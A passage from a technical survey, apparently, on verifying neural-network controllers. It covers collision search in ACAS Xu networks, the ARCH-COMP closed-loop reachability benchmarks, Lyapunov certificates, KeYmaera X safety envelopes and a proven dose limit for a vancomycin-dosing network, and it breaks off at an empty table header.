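The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states without rounding, and the aircraft still collided, so the fault was in the original networks. When a collision occurs only in the rounded system, their method halves the cell sizes and searches again. They prove that repeating this eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

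A system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In one case, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100. If neither had turned, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The network advised a weak right turn, which took the ownship back across the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later they were 254 feet apart.

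In another case, the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second and began to turn as soon as the intruder was in range, 56 seconds before the collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented the collision, but the ownship flew about 7,900 feet in that time, enough to get well clear of an intruder flying straight. Its turn brought it almost onto the intruder's heading, and the intruder, flying at 1,113 feet per second, caught up from behind.

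A third collision involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. Christensen and colleagues think the same jump explains many of the errors in their turn networks, and propose using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead.

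Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Under the same assumptions, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft shared an altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes converged. In 150 million shared-altitude encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second.

### Favourable assumptions

Bak and Tran assume that both aircraft fly at constant speed, that the intruder flies straight, that the sensors are perfect, and that the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Real encounters are harder because intruders manoeuvre, sensors are noisy and pilots take time to react.

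This makes the collisions more informative. A counterexample only has to be possible, and a real collision-avoidance system has to cope with intruders that fly straight. Earlier simulations with sensor noise had put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but, as Bak and Tran point out, they didn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions. The collisions here occurred without sensor noise, so noise can't explain them.

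For a safety proof, the same assumptions are a weakness, because the proof doesn't apply when they fail. Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the position and speed cells, which gave

16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 3,686,400 cells.

The program proved the rounded system safe for all of them in 32 minutes. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system with the ownship flying at 964.

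The lowest speed the proof covers is about 680 miles an hour, faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would close this gap, but they didn't do so in these experiments. The gap doesn't affect the collisions they found, which occur at the times checked.

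To compare computing time with an earlier method, they also analysed encounters with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof took 60.6 seconds, or at most 2.2 processor-hours on their server. The earlier method, which worked forwards in time and analysed smaller networks at the same speeds, had taken 227 processor-hours.

### Plants that aren't linear

Tracing sets of states backwards in time exactly requires a plant that is linear while the action is constant, which rules out most machines. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, work forwards instead and accept some approximation. Their tool, BBReach, divides the set of current states along the grid lines, runs the network once for each piece, and encloses every state reachable from that piece in the next time step. It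 then merges neighbouring pieces to limit their number.

One of their examples follows ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = a, with cells 0.1 wide. If the network's action is 0.5 on a piece with x₁ between 0.15 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3, then after 0.1 seconds x₁ is between 0.172 and 0.232 and x₂ is between 0.25 and 0.35. Only the plant's motion is approximated, because the network's action is the same for the whole piece.

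The network is trained with the rounding layer in place, so it learns to act on rounded states. On seven tasks with two to six state variables, these networks earned about as much reward as ordinary ones, and training took only a few seconds longer. In one task, BBReach proved that the system reached its goal safely, while two tools that analyse the network's weights failed because their bounds became too wide. The comparison isn't exact, since those tools analysed a separate network trained without rounding. Whereas a failed proof in Bak and Tran's method leads to a real counterexample, one in BBReach may not, because its enclosing sets can contain states that the system never reaches.

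### When the grid becomes too large

If each of n inputs can take k values, the grid has k^n points. Jia and Rinard's networks processed between one and two million points a second on a single core, so a million a second is a realistic speed for a small network.

| Inputs | Values per input | Runs | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 100 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^26 years |
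| 20 | 5 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 3 years |
| 20 | 4 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| 20 | 3 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 58 minutes |

For five inputs, exhaustively testing an open-loop property can take less computing than building a shield, as can proving the property with a modern verifier. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, which would take 20 minutes at the same speed. No computer will ever finish testing a network with 20 inputs at a useful resolution. *CAREER* (Bak, 2024), a summary of a research project on input quantization, therefore limits its goal to controllers with few inputs.

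A coarser grid makes it practical to test networks with more inputs, but with only three values, each input conveys little more than "low", "medium" or "high". Refining the grid requires many more tests, because halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 32 with five inputs and by about a million with 20.

The cells can also be non-uniform. In *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026) train a controller that learns to divide the states into regions and assigns each region a fixed sequence of commands. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, it needed 157 times fewer command sequences than a uniform grid to stay within its safe set. They prove that it stays there by checking each region with a polynomial approximation of the quadrotor's motion near hover. The method doesn't help with a network that is already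 trained, because the controller has to be designed this way from the start.

Many combinations of inputs may also never occur. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a policy that receives 47 measurements of a patient with sepsis. A grid with 100 values for each measurement would have 10^94 points, but the plant model, built from about 17,000 patient records, has a finite list of states. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, runs the policy to get its action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each added state until it finds no new ones. It can then calculate the probability of survival under the policy. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a policy for maintaining a network of bridges and obtains a failure probability of 3.55%. These probabilities are exact for the models, but the models may be wrong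 about patients or bridges.

### Cameras

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10^925 possible images. Almost none of them look like anything a camera would record, but *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the set of images possible in the real world has no precise mathematical definition.

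Rounding the vehicle's position instead of the pixels doesn't solve the problem. The vehicle can't move to the nearest grid point before it takes a picture, so the deployed system can't include a rounding layer. If one network estimates the position from the image and another chooses the action, an engineer can round the estimate and test the second network exhaustively, but the first network remains unchecked.

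The usual alternative is to replace the camera during verification with a generative network trained to produce an image from the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers. Together, the generator and the controller form a network with few inputs. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the generated images don't have to match the real ones pixel by pixel, as long as the controller responds to both in the same way.

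*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the vehicle's states into cells and first searches each cell for failures by simulation. It then bounds all the images the generator can produce for that cell, the controller's actions and the states that follow. Because the real vehicle can be anywhere in the cell, running the network at one point isn't enough, and the method needs a verifier that uses the weights of both the generator and the controller. The proof holds for the generated images and extends to the real camera only as far as the generator reproduces everything that affects the controller.

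## Proving the whole control loop safe: the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

A verifier with access to a network's weights can track a whole set of states around the closed loop without a rounding layer, using the plant's equations for the motion between decisions. If the tracked set never includes an unsafe state, no run that starts in the initial set can reach one. Researchers compare tools for this every year in ARCH-COMP, whose category for neural controllers is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP.

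### How the error grows

Closed-loop reachability works in four steps:

1. Enclose the current states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that shape, using bound propagation as for ACAS Xu.
3. Use the plant's equations to find a new shape that contains every state these actions could lead to before the next decision.
4. Check the new shape for unsafe states, then return to step 2.

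Each shape usually includes some states that the system can't reach. The next step treats them as real, so the error can grow.

The vehicle in its lane, with x′ = x + 0.1u, shows how fast this can happen. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and the network always outputs u = −x. The true next state is 0.9x, so the range shrinks by a tenth at each step. A tool that keeps only ranges records that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, but not that they have opposite signs, so it computes a next range of −1.1 to 1.1. After ten steps, its range is −2.59 to 2.59, while the true range is −0.35 to 0.35.

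Splitting the starting set into narrower pieces reduces the error. A piece with centre c and half-width r becomes one with centre 0.9c and half-width 1.1r, so the factor of 1.1 multiplies a smaller error when the piece is narrow.

| Pieces | Largest distance after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| True value | 0.35 |

The computing time rises in proportion to the number of pieces. With four state variables, cutting each range into ten makes 10,000 pieces.

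It is often better to track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a verifier shows that a real network's action is always within 0.2 of −x. The distance is then at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 after one step and at most 0.48 after ten steps, without any splitting.

The four tools in the 2026 competition bound the system's behaviour in different ways. CORA describes both the plant's states and the network's outputs with polynomials in shared variables. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, bounding the network between linear functions and the plant's motion with Taylor models (polynomials plus an error range). JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but a simpler linear description for the network. immrax builds a larger system in which a single simulated run gives bounds on all runs of the original. This makes immrax very fast, but its method assumes that the network updates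 its action continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action fixed until the next decision.

### The 2026 results

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran all four tools on the same server. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, each pairing a controller with a property. Together, the tools proved 14 properties, refuted seven and left two open. The table omits immrax, which has results for only six instances. A dash means the report gives no figure.

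| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | Horizon | Decisions | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 50 | Proved | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating arm (TORA), stay in limits | 4 | 300 | 20 s | 20 | Proved | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| TORA, reach a target (two networks) | 4 | 60 each | 5 s | 10 | Both proved | 2.4 s, 4.7 s | 5.9 s, 7.1 s | 0.1 s each |
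| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 50 | Proved | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 s | 20 | Proved | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | – | 1 s | 20 | Proved | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 4 | – | 0.4 s | 20 | Refuted | 5.6 s | 1.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 2 s | 20 | Refuted | 6.8 s | 6.1 s | 1.9 s |
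| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 30 | Proved | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 50 | Proved | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 30 | Proved | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 30 | Proved | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance (8 instances) | 3 | 100 in each of 9 networks | 10 s | 10 | 3 proved, 5 refuted | under 0.3 s each | under 0.4 s each | under 0.1 s each (4 instances) |
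| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | 40 | Open | Undecided | – | Undecided |
| CartPole | 4 | – | 10 s | 500 | Open | Undecided | Undecided | – |

Most of the proofs took seconds, similar to the 14 to 254 seconds Aegis took to build its shields. But none of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, while the two CartPole networks that Aegis shielded had 0.7 million and 7 million.

Refuting a property usually takes less work than proving one. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one violates the property, recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds. The simulations need only the network's outputs and a simulator, so someone without the weights could find the same failures but couldn't compute the guaranteed bounds.

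The size of the starting set matters as much as the number of variables. In attitude control, each of the six variables starts within a range of 0.01. The quadrotor's position and velocity start within 0.4 of zero in each of three directions. CROWN-Reach had to split this set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour to prove that the quadrotor reaches the right altitude. JuliaReach could prove this only after reducing each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves one part in 10^12 of the original volume.

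Both open instances have only four state variables. In the docking task, the spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 × d, where d is its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. At one corner of the starting set, the speed is also close to the limit (0.396 against 0.403), so an enclosure even 2% too large there can make the proof fail. JuliaReach completed the proof when the range of starting velocities was halved.

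CartPole requires 500 decisions, ten times as many as any other benchmark, and the system must end up within 0.001 of its target. CORA proved this only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

The vertical collision-avoidance benchmark is related to ACAS X. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards the intruder's altitude. The property requires at least 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds, but the aircraft don't meet horizontally for 25 seconds, so a violation isn't a near mid-air collision. Each instance fixes a rule for how hard the pilot accelerates after an advisory, so the three proofs don't cover every response the advisories allow.

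The 2025 round used the same benchmarks and hardware and produced almost identical verdicts (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main improvement since then is in JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40, and its proof for the single pendulum takes 4 seconds instead of 11. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It split the single pendulum's starting set into 1,400 pieces and needed 99 seconds for a proof that CROWN-Reach completed in 0.6. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also found little change from 2024, with only one more instance proved. The competition therefore shows more progress in speed than in the difficulty of the systems that tools can handle.

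### One pendulum, several verdicts

CROWN-Reach's 0.6 seconds can't be compared directly with the 1,107 seconds it took to build the 2019 pendulum shield, because the two pendulums pose different problems. The competition's pendulum starts between 57 and 67 degrees from upright, moving at 0 to 11 degrees a second. It must come within 57 degrees of upright in the first half second, then stay between that angle and upright until one second has passed. The 2019 pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright, moving at up to 20 degrees a second in either direction, which makes its starting set about 14 times as large. The proof for its backup controller covers unlimited time. The plants, networks and computers also differ, and the competition's pendulum has gravity set to 1 instead of 9.8.

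Small changes to the model can also change whether a property is proved or refuted. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the pendulum's property when each action was held for 0.05 seconds, but when actions were updated continuously, immrax found a run that was still outside the limit after half a second. The timing of updates may affect attitude control too, although Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result there as a refutation in their table and describe it as a proof in their text.

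Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, replaced the continuous plants with Euler steps, as the organisers specify for tools that work in discrete time. The pendulum's property then failed, and so did the two TORA properties about reaching a target. In TORA, a cart swings on a spring, and its swing would stay the same size if not for a small force from the arm. Each Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies the swing by √1.25, making it about three times as large after ten steps, so the cart overshoots the target. The TORA failures therefore come from the approximation and aren't evidence of a fault in the network.

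### From one second to all time

A proof for 20 decisions doesn't cover the 21st, and each further step can add more error. Sometimes a finite calculation covers unlimited time. In the lane example, every state within 1 of the centre moves to within 0.92 of it. The new set lies inside the old one, so the same calculation applies at every later step.

Where the sets don't shrink so conveniently, engineers can look for a certificate. The barrier certificates in the 2019 experiments were polynomials, but a certificate can also be a second neural network trained together with the controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check three kinds:

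- A barrier function is positive or zero inside a safe set, and its rate of change on the way to the boundary is limited so that the system can't cross it.
- A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step. The system therefore approaches the target.
- A contraction metric measures the distance between two runs of the same system and shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, so all runs converge.

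In the lane example, V = x² is a Lyapunov function because V(0.9x) = 0.81V(x). Two vehicles that start 0.2 apart are 0.18 apart after one step, so the ordinary distance between them is a contraction metric.

The verifier has to check such a condition over a box, but a certificate usually holds only in a region of a different shape. Li and colleagues therefore exempt states outside that region. For a discrete-time Lyapunov function V, every state x in the box must either have V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts it outside the region, or have a next state x′ that is in the box and satisfies V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). If the check succeeds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to the target. Checking a single step is enough, however long the system will run.

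V and its decrease are almost zero close to the target, so even a tiny error in the bounds can make the decrease impossible to verify. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small region around the target and prove that the system enters this region and stays there.

Such a certificate can be trained by searching for counterexamples, which are states that break the condition, and adding them to the training data. This can leave a network that satisfies the condition but is hard to verify. Certified training instead uses the verifier's bounds. It divides the state space into boxes, computes a lower bound on the safety margin in each, and adjusts the weights to raise any bound below zero. If a bound doesn't rise, the algorithm splits the box. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one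 trained on counterexamples.

The navigation benchmark provides similar evidence about training. Its two controllers have the same size and task, but the robust one learned from sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller 181 times faster than the standard one. But training for robustness doesn't guarantee that a given property holds. The double pendulum's "more robust" controller violated its property, although that property had tighter limits than the other controller's.

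If a finished controller can't be retrained, an engineer can still use its weights and the plant's equations to look for a certificate that fits it.

### Putting the plant into the network verifier

Tools such as CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the network and the plant separately, which can lose part of the connection between them at every step. RAIL, an interface by Akinwande and colleagues, bounds the plant's equations between linear functions, just as a verifier bounds a network's units.

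For example, a vehicle's motion may depend on v × c, its speed times the cosine of its heading. If v is between 1 and 2 and c is between 0.5 and 1, this product is at least 0.5v + c − 0.5 and at most 0.5v + 2c − 1. RAIL obtains bounds of this kind for a whole term at once. It starts from lower and upper bounds at the points of a grid, chooses a slope for a plane, and shifts the plane until it lies below all the lower bounds. A second plane lies above all the upper bounds.

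The plant then becomes another layer of the computation, and 50 decisions form a single chain of networks and plants. A verifier can trace a bound on the final state back to the starting state without enclosing the states in a new box at each step.

The accompanying algorithm, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to this chain. It can split the starting set, as other tools do, or the range of a state variable at a later step. In tests on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing later splits reduced the volume of the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 but made the calculations take 25% and 15% longer.

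Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, all with Euler steps. Four of the properties were false in this setting, and for those they measured only how long each tool took to compute the reachable sets. The table shows the other eight.

| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s | Failed |
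| TORA, stay in limits | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | Failed |
| Unicycle | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | Failed | Failed |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | Failed | 20.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Navigation, standard | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | Failed | Failed |
| Navigation, robust | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | Failed | Failed |
| Quadrotor | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Spacecraft docking | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties and CORA proved five. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, two older tools that encode the whole problem for an optimisation solver, proved three each. On the unicycle benchmark, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348.

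The comparison applies only to discrete time. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its code. The modified version failed on six instances that the original had proved in the competition, and CORA failed on the quadrotor, which it had proved there in half a minute.

The TORA result also conflicts with the published settings. Suppose a cart starts at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65. With Euler steps of one second, its position reaches about −2.7 on the third step whatever the network does, and the limit is −2. Either the experiment used shorter steps or the proof is wrong.

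CLIPPER can also split individual neurons, but it never did so on these benchmarks. On the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 units were undecided in the first pass. Most of the error came from the plant, which helps explain why verifiers handle much larger networks in open-loop problems than in these closed loops.

Akinwande and colleagues say CLIPPER's main limitation is its use of boxes. The smallest upright box around a square that has turned 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If a tool encloses each turned box in a new one, the box after eight turns is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the square itself is back where it started. Akinwande and colleagues think this growth explains why CLIPPER is slower on the unicycle and navigation tasks, where the vehicle turns.

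They also tried a larger, image-based controller for emergency braking, in which a generative network stands in for the camera. An earlier analysis had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's analysis proved 1,116 of these safe. For 1,105 of the 1,116, however, a calculation that ignores the network was enough, because drag alone would slow the car in time to avoid a collision. Only the other 11 required analysing the network. The experiments took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues expect that deciding the remaining 2,752 cells will require splitting neurons.

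### When the controller has only an estimate

Another way to verify a camera-based controller is to leave out the images and assume a limit on the error in the position estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They assume the error always takes the most dangerous value within the limit.

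Suppose the vehicle in its lane must stay within 0.5 of the centre, but its estimate of x can be wrong by up to 0.6. It steers by the estimate x + e, so

x′ = x − 0.1(x + e) = 0.9x − 0.1e.

At x = 0.49 the vehicle is still within the limit, but with e = −0.6 it moves to 0.501. From any starting position beyond 0.489, the vehicle can therefore exceed the limit within one step. Working back another step lowers this boundary to 0.477, and working back 18 steps leaves no safe starting position. If the error never exceeds 0.5, every position within the limit stays safe.

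Hamilton-Jacobi analysis does this calculation in continuous time. It starts with a function l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failed ones. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the worst errors and disturbances can force between time t and the end of the horizon, starting from state x. V equals l at the end of the horizon, and a differential equation determines V at earlier times. If V is positive at the starting state, the system stays safe until the end of the horizon.

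At each state, the calculation must find the most harmful error, which it can do exactly for a linear controller. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound the actions the network could choose given any estimate within the error limit, then assume the worst action in that range. The result is sound but may classify some safe states as unsafe. They apply the method to a rover with a neural controller and to an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centreline using a camera on its wing.

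The calculation avoids the growing boxes of the other tools, but standard solvers store V on a grid, so each added state variable multiplies the computing time and memory needed. The guarantee also depends on the error limit. Lin and colleagues note that an engineer can always choose a limit large enough to cover every error that occurs in use, though this makes the result more pessimistic. To choose that limit, the engineer has to know how large the errors can be, which for a camera network usually means testing it in the light and weather in which it will be used.

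## Checking the network against a proven safe region: drug dosing and aircraft

Closed-loop reachability tracks the network and the plant together, so errors from both build up at every step. An engineer can avoid this by analyzing them separately. The first step is to prove, for the plant alone, that if the state s is in a safe region and the action a satisfies a rule G(s, a), the plant stays in that region at least until the next decision.

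The second task is to make sure that the network's actions satisfy G. A program can act as a shield by checking G at every step and replacing any action that violates it. Alternatively, a verifier can prove once that the network satisfies G everywhere in the safe region. This is an open-loop problem, like verifying the ACAS Xu properties.

### One rule, two uses

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a car that must keep its position p above zero, as if there were a wall at p = 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. If v is negative, the car is closest to the wall just before the next decision, at p + Tv. If v is positive, the car moves away. The rule is therefore

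G(p, v): p + Tv > 0.

With T = 0.5 seconds, this means v > −2p. Suppose a network always drives towards the wall at 4 metres a second, so v = −4. At p = 3 metres, p + Tv is 1, so a shield lets the action through. At p = 1, it is −1, so the shield substitutes v = 0, which satisfies G at every positive p. The check takes one multiplication and one addition, but the car has to do it at every decision.

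For a network that computes v = −relu(p − 1), a verifier has to show that relu(p − 1) < 2p for every positive p. The left side is 0 when p is at most 1 and p − 1 when p is greater than 1, and both are less than 2p, so the network can run without a shield. The proof fails for v = −relu(3p − 1), because at p = 1 the velocity is −2 and p + Tv is 0.

A violation of G doesn't always lead to an accident. If the controller actually ran every tenth of a second, a car starting at p = 1 under this last network would stop a third of a metre from the wall. G has to allow for the longest permitted delay, so it rejects some actions that would turn out harmless.

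For realistic plants, G can come from a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for programs that contain differential equations. The engineer defines a control envelope, the set of actions a controller may take in each state, and proves that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A method called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into G, a formula that relates the controller's input to its output.

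Prebet and colleagues describe two ways to use the formula at run time. VeriPhy generates verified code that checks each action and switches to a fallback controller if the check fails. Justified Speculative Control suits networks that give each possible action a probability, since it picks the most probable action that satisfies G. A one-off proof is useful when there is no obvious fallback. But only a monitor running alongside the plant can detect when the plant stops behaving like the model. ModelPlex can also generate such monitors.

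They also derived a rule for a car on a single-lane road with another car ahead or behind. When they checked two networks trained in a widely used highway simulator, they found many counterexamples, partly because the simulator didn't match the written specification. The networks had therefore learned to drive under different assumptions from those in the proof.

### Limiting the dose of an antibiotic

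Vancomycin treats serious bacterial infections, but too much can damage the kidneys and too little may not cure the patient. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proved that, in their model of the body, the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit C_safe.

The model treats the body as a single volume V. A dose D adds the following concentration after t hours:

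C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ is the rate at which the blood absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which the body removes it. The concentration rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. With several doses, the model adds up their contributions.

Suppose the concentration is c when the controller chooses the next dose. The rule is that c plus the new dose's peak must not exceed the limit:

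G(c, D): c + C(D, t*) ≤ C_safe.

This is enough as long as doses are at least t* apart. All earlier doses are then past their peaks, so together they never contribute more than c again, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next decision and, by induction on the number of doses, throughout treatment of any length.

For example, if kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres, the peak comes after 2.6 hours, and each milligram raises the concentration by at most 0.0155 milligrams per litre. If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the patient is at 30, the rule allows a dose of up to about 646 milligrams.

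The exponentials depend only on the patient's constants, so once those are known, the rule becomes c + mD ≤ C_safe for a fixed number m. An ordinary network verifier can check this rule because it is linear in both the concentration and the dose.

### Dividing the proof between two programs

Sirman and colleagues wrote the specification in Vehicle, a language that translates it for two other programs. One of them, the network verifier Marabou (the successor to Reluplex), checks that the network satisfies the rule for every concentration up to the limit and every patient aged 18 to 89, weighing 50 to 100 kilograms, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and 7,500 to 20,000 white blood cells per microlitre.

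The other program is Rocq, a proof assistant in which people write proofs and a small trusted program checks every step. The Rocq proof treats the network as an unknown function. It shows that any function that satisfies the rule and never returns a negative dose keeps the modelled concentration within the limit. This proof contains all the reasoning about exponentials and unlimited time.

Marabou can't represent the exponentials exactly, so the specification uses upper and lower bounds on them, which Rocq has to confirm. Marabou also can't handle the strict inequalities that arise when it searches for a violation of a "less than or equal to" rule, so Sirman and colleagues required the network's dose to be strictly positive and the concentration strictly below the limit. But a patient at the limit can safely receive only a dose of zero, which contradicts the first requirement. They therefore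 required the network to return a dose below a tiny amount ε whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and counted any dose below ε as zero. A real dosing system would also have to treat those doses as zero.

The network has five inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients treated for 24 days by a hand-written dosing rule. Sirman and colleagues built it to demonstrate the method and didn't evaluate how well it treats infections. They also don't report how long the verification took.

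### What the dosing proof leaves out

A network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy the same safety property. The proof rules out overdoses, but underdosing is also dangerous, and only clinical testing or a second property could address it.

The proof also depends on the patient's constants. In the example above, suppose the true volume is 40 litres instead of 50. The permitted dose of 646 milligrams then raises the concentration by 12.5 milligrams per litre, to 42.5. The sum of doses has no margin for such errors in this model, because the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration and the contributions of separate doses therefore add up exactly. Sirman and colleagues describe the sum as an overestimate, which would provide some margin.

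Their published formula for the total also leaves out any drug already in the blood before the first dose. This is easy to fix, because the leftover drug only declines, and a controller that measures the actual concentration will account for it.

Other limits come from the choice of inputs. A healthy adult can have as few as about 4,000 white blood cells per microlitre, so a patient who recovers may leave the range that Marabou checked. The model also describes a drug taken by mouth, whereas doctors treat serious vancomycin-sensitive infections intravenously because the gut absorbs very little vancomycin.

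Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. This risk is real, since some verifiers produced false proofs in VNN-COMP 2025. Sirman and colleagues add that many systems have no linear rule, and that the work takes too much time to be attractive unless a critical safety property is at stake.

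For this controller, a shield would be much simpler. A program could cap each dose at (C_safe − c)/m, which takes one subtraction and one division every 12 hours. It would work with any network, without access to its weights, and could use updated estimates of the patient's constants. The proof shows that the network would never need the cap, but leaving the cap out would save almost no computation.

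### Deriving the rule for aircraft

Rules for vehicles are rarely linear, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at speed v, the gap is p, and the brakes can reduce v by B every second. If the car accelerates by a for the next T seconds, it must still have room to brake afterwards:

p − vT − ½aT² > (v + aT)² / (2B).

With v = 10 metres a second, B = 5, T = 0.5 and a = 1, the gap must exceed 16.15 metres. Braking immediately needs only 10 metres. The safe region consists of the states where braking immediately would stop the car in time, so the car always has at least one permitted action.

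In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced VerSAILLE, which checks a network against such a rule. It starts with an envelope proved safe in KeYmaera X, obtains G with ModelPlex, and uses a verifier to search for a state in the safe region where the network's action violates G. They proved that if no such state exists, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

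Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints in a simple logical form, so Teuber and colleagues also built a translator called Mosaic. It encloses each curved constraint between straight lines and divides the inputs into regions so the verifier doesn't analyse the same region repeatedly. Mosaic produced 19,000 separate problems for their aircraft example, compared with up to 39 trillion that a simpler translation could have produced.

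Straight-line approximations can produce false counterexamples. To remove these counterexamples, the tool examines regions where every ReLU is fixed as either active or inactive, so the network is a single linear formula. In each region, a solver can check the original curved constraint against that formula without analysing the whole network again.

The aircraft example is a vertical collision-avoidance system related to ACAS X. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has 270 ReLUs and outputs an advisory to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from an earlier formal proof about ACAS X. They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds away.

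| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Time to first counterexample | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
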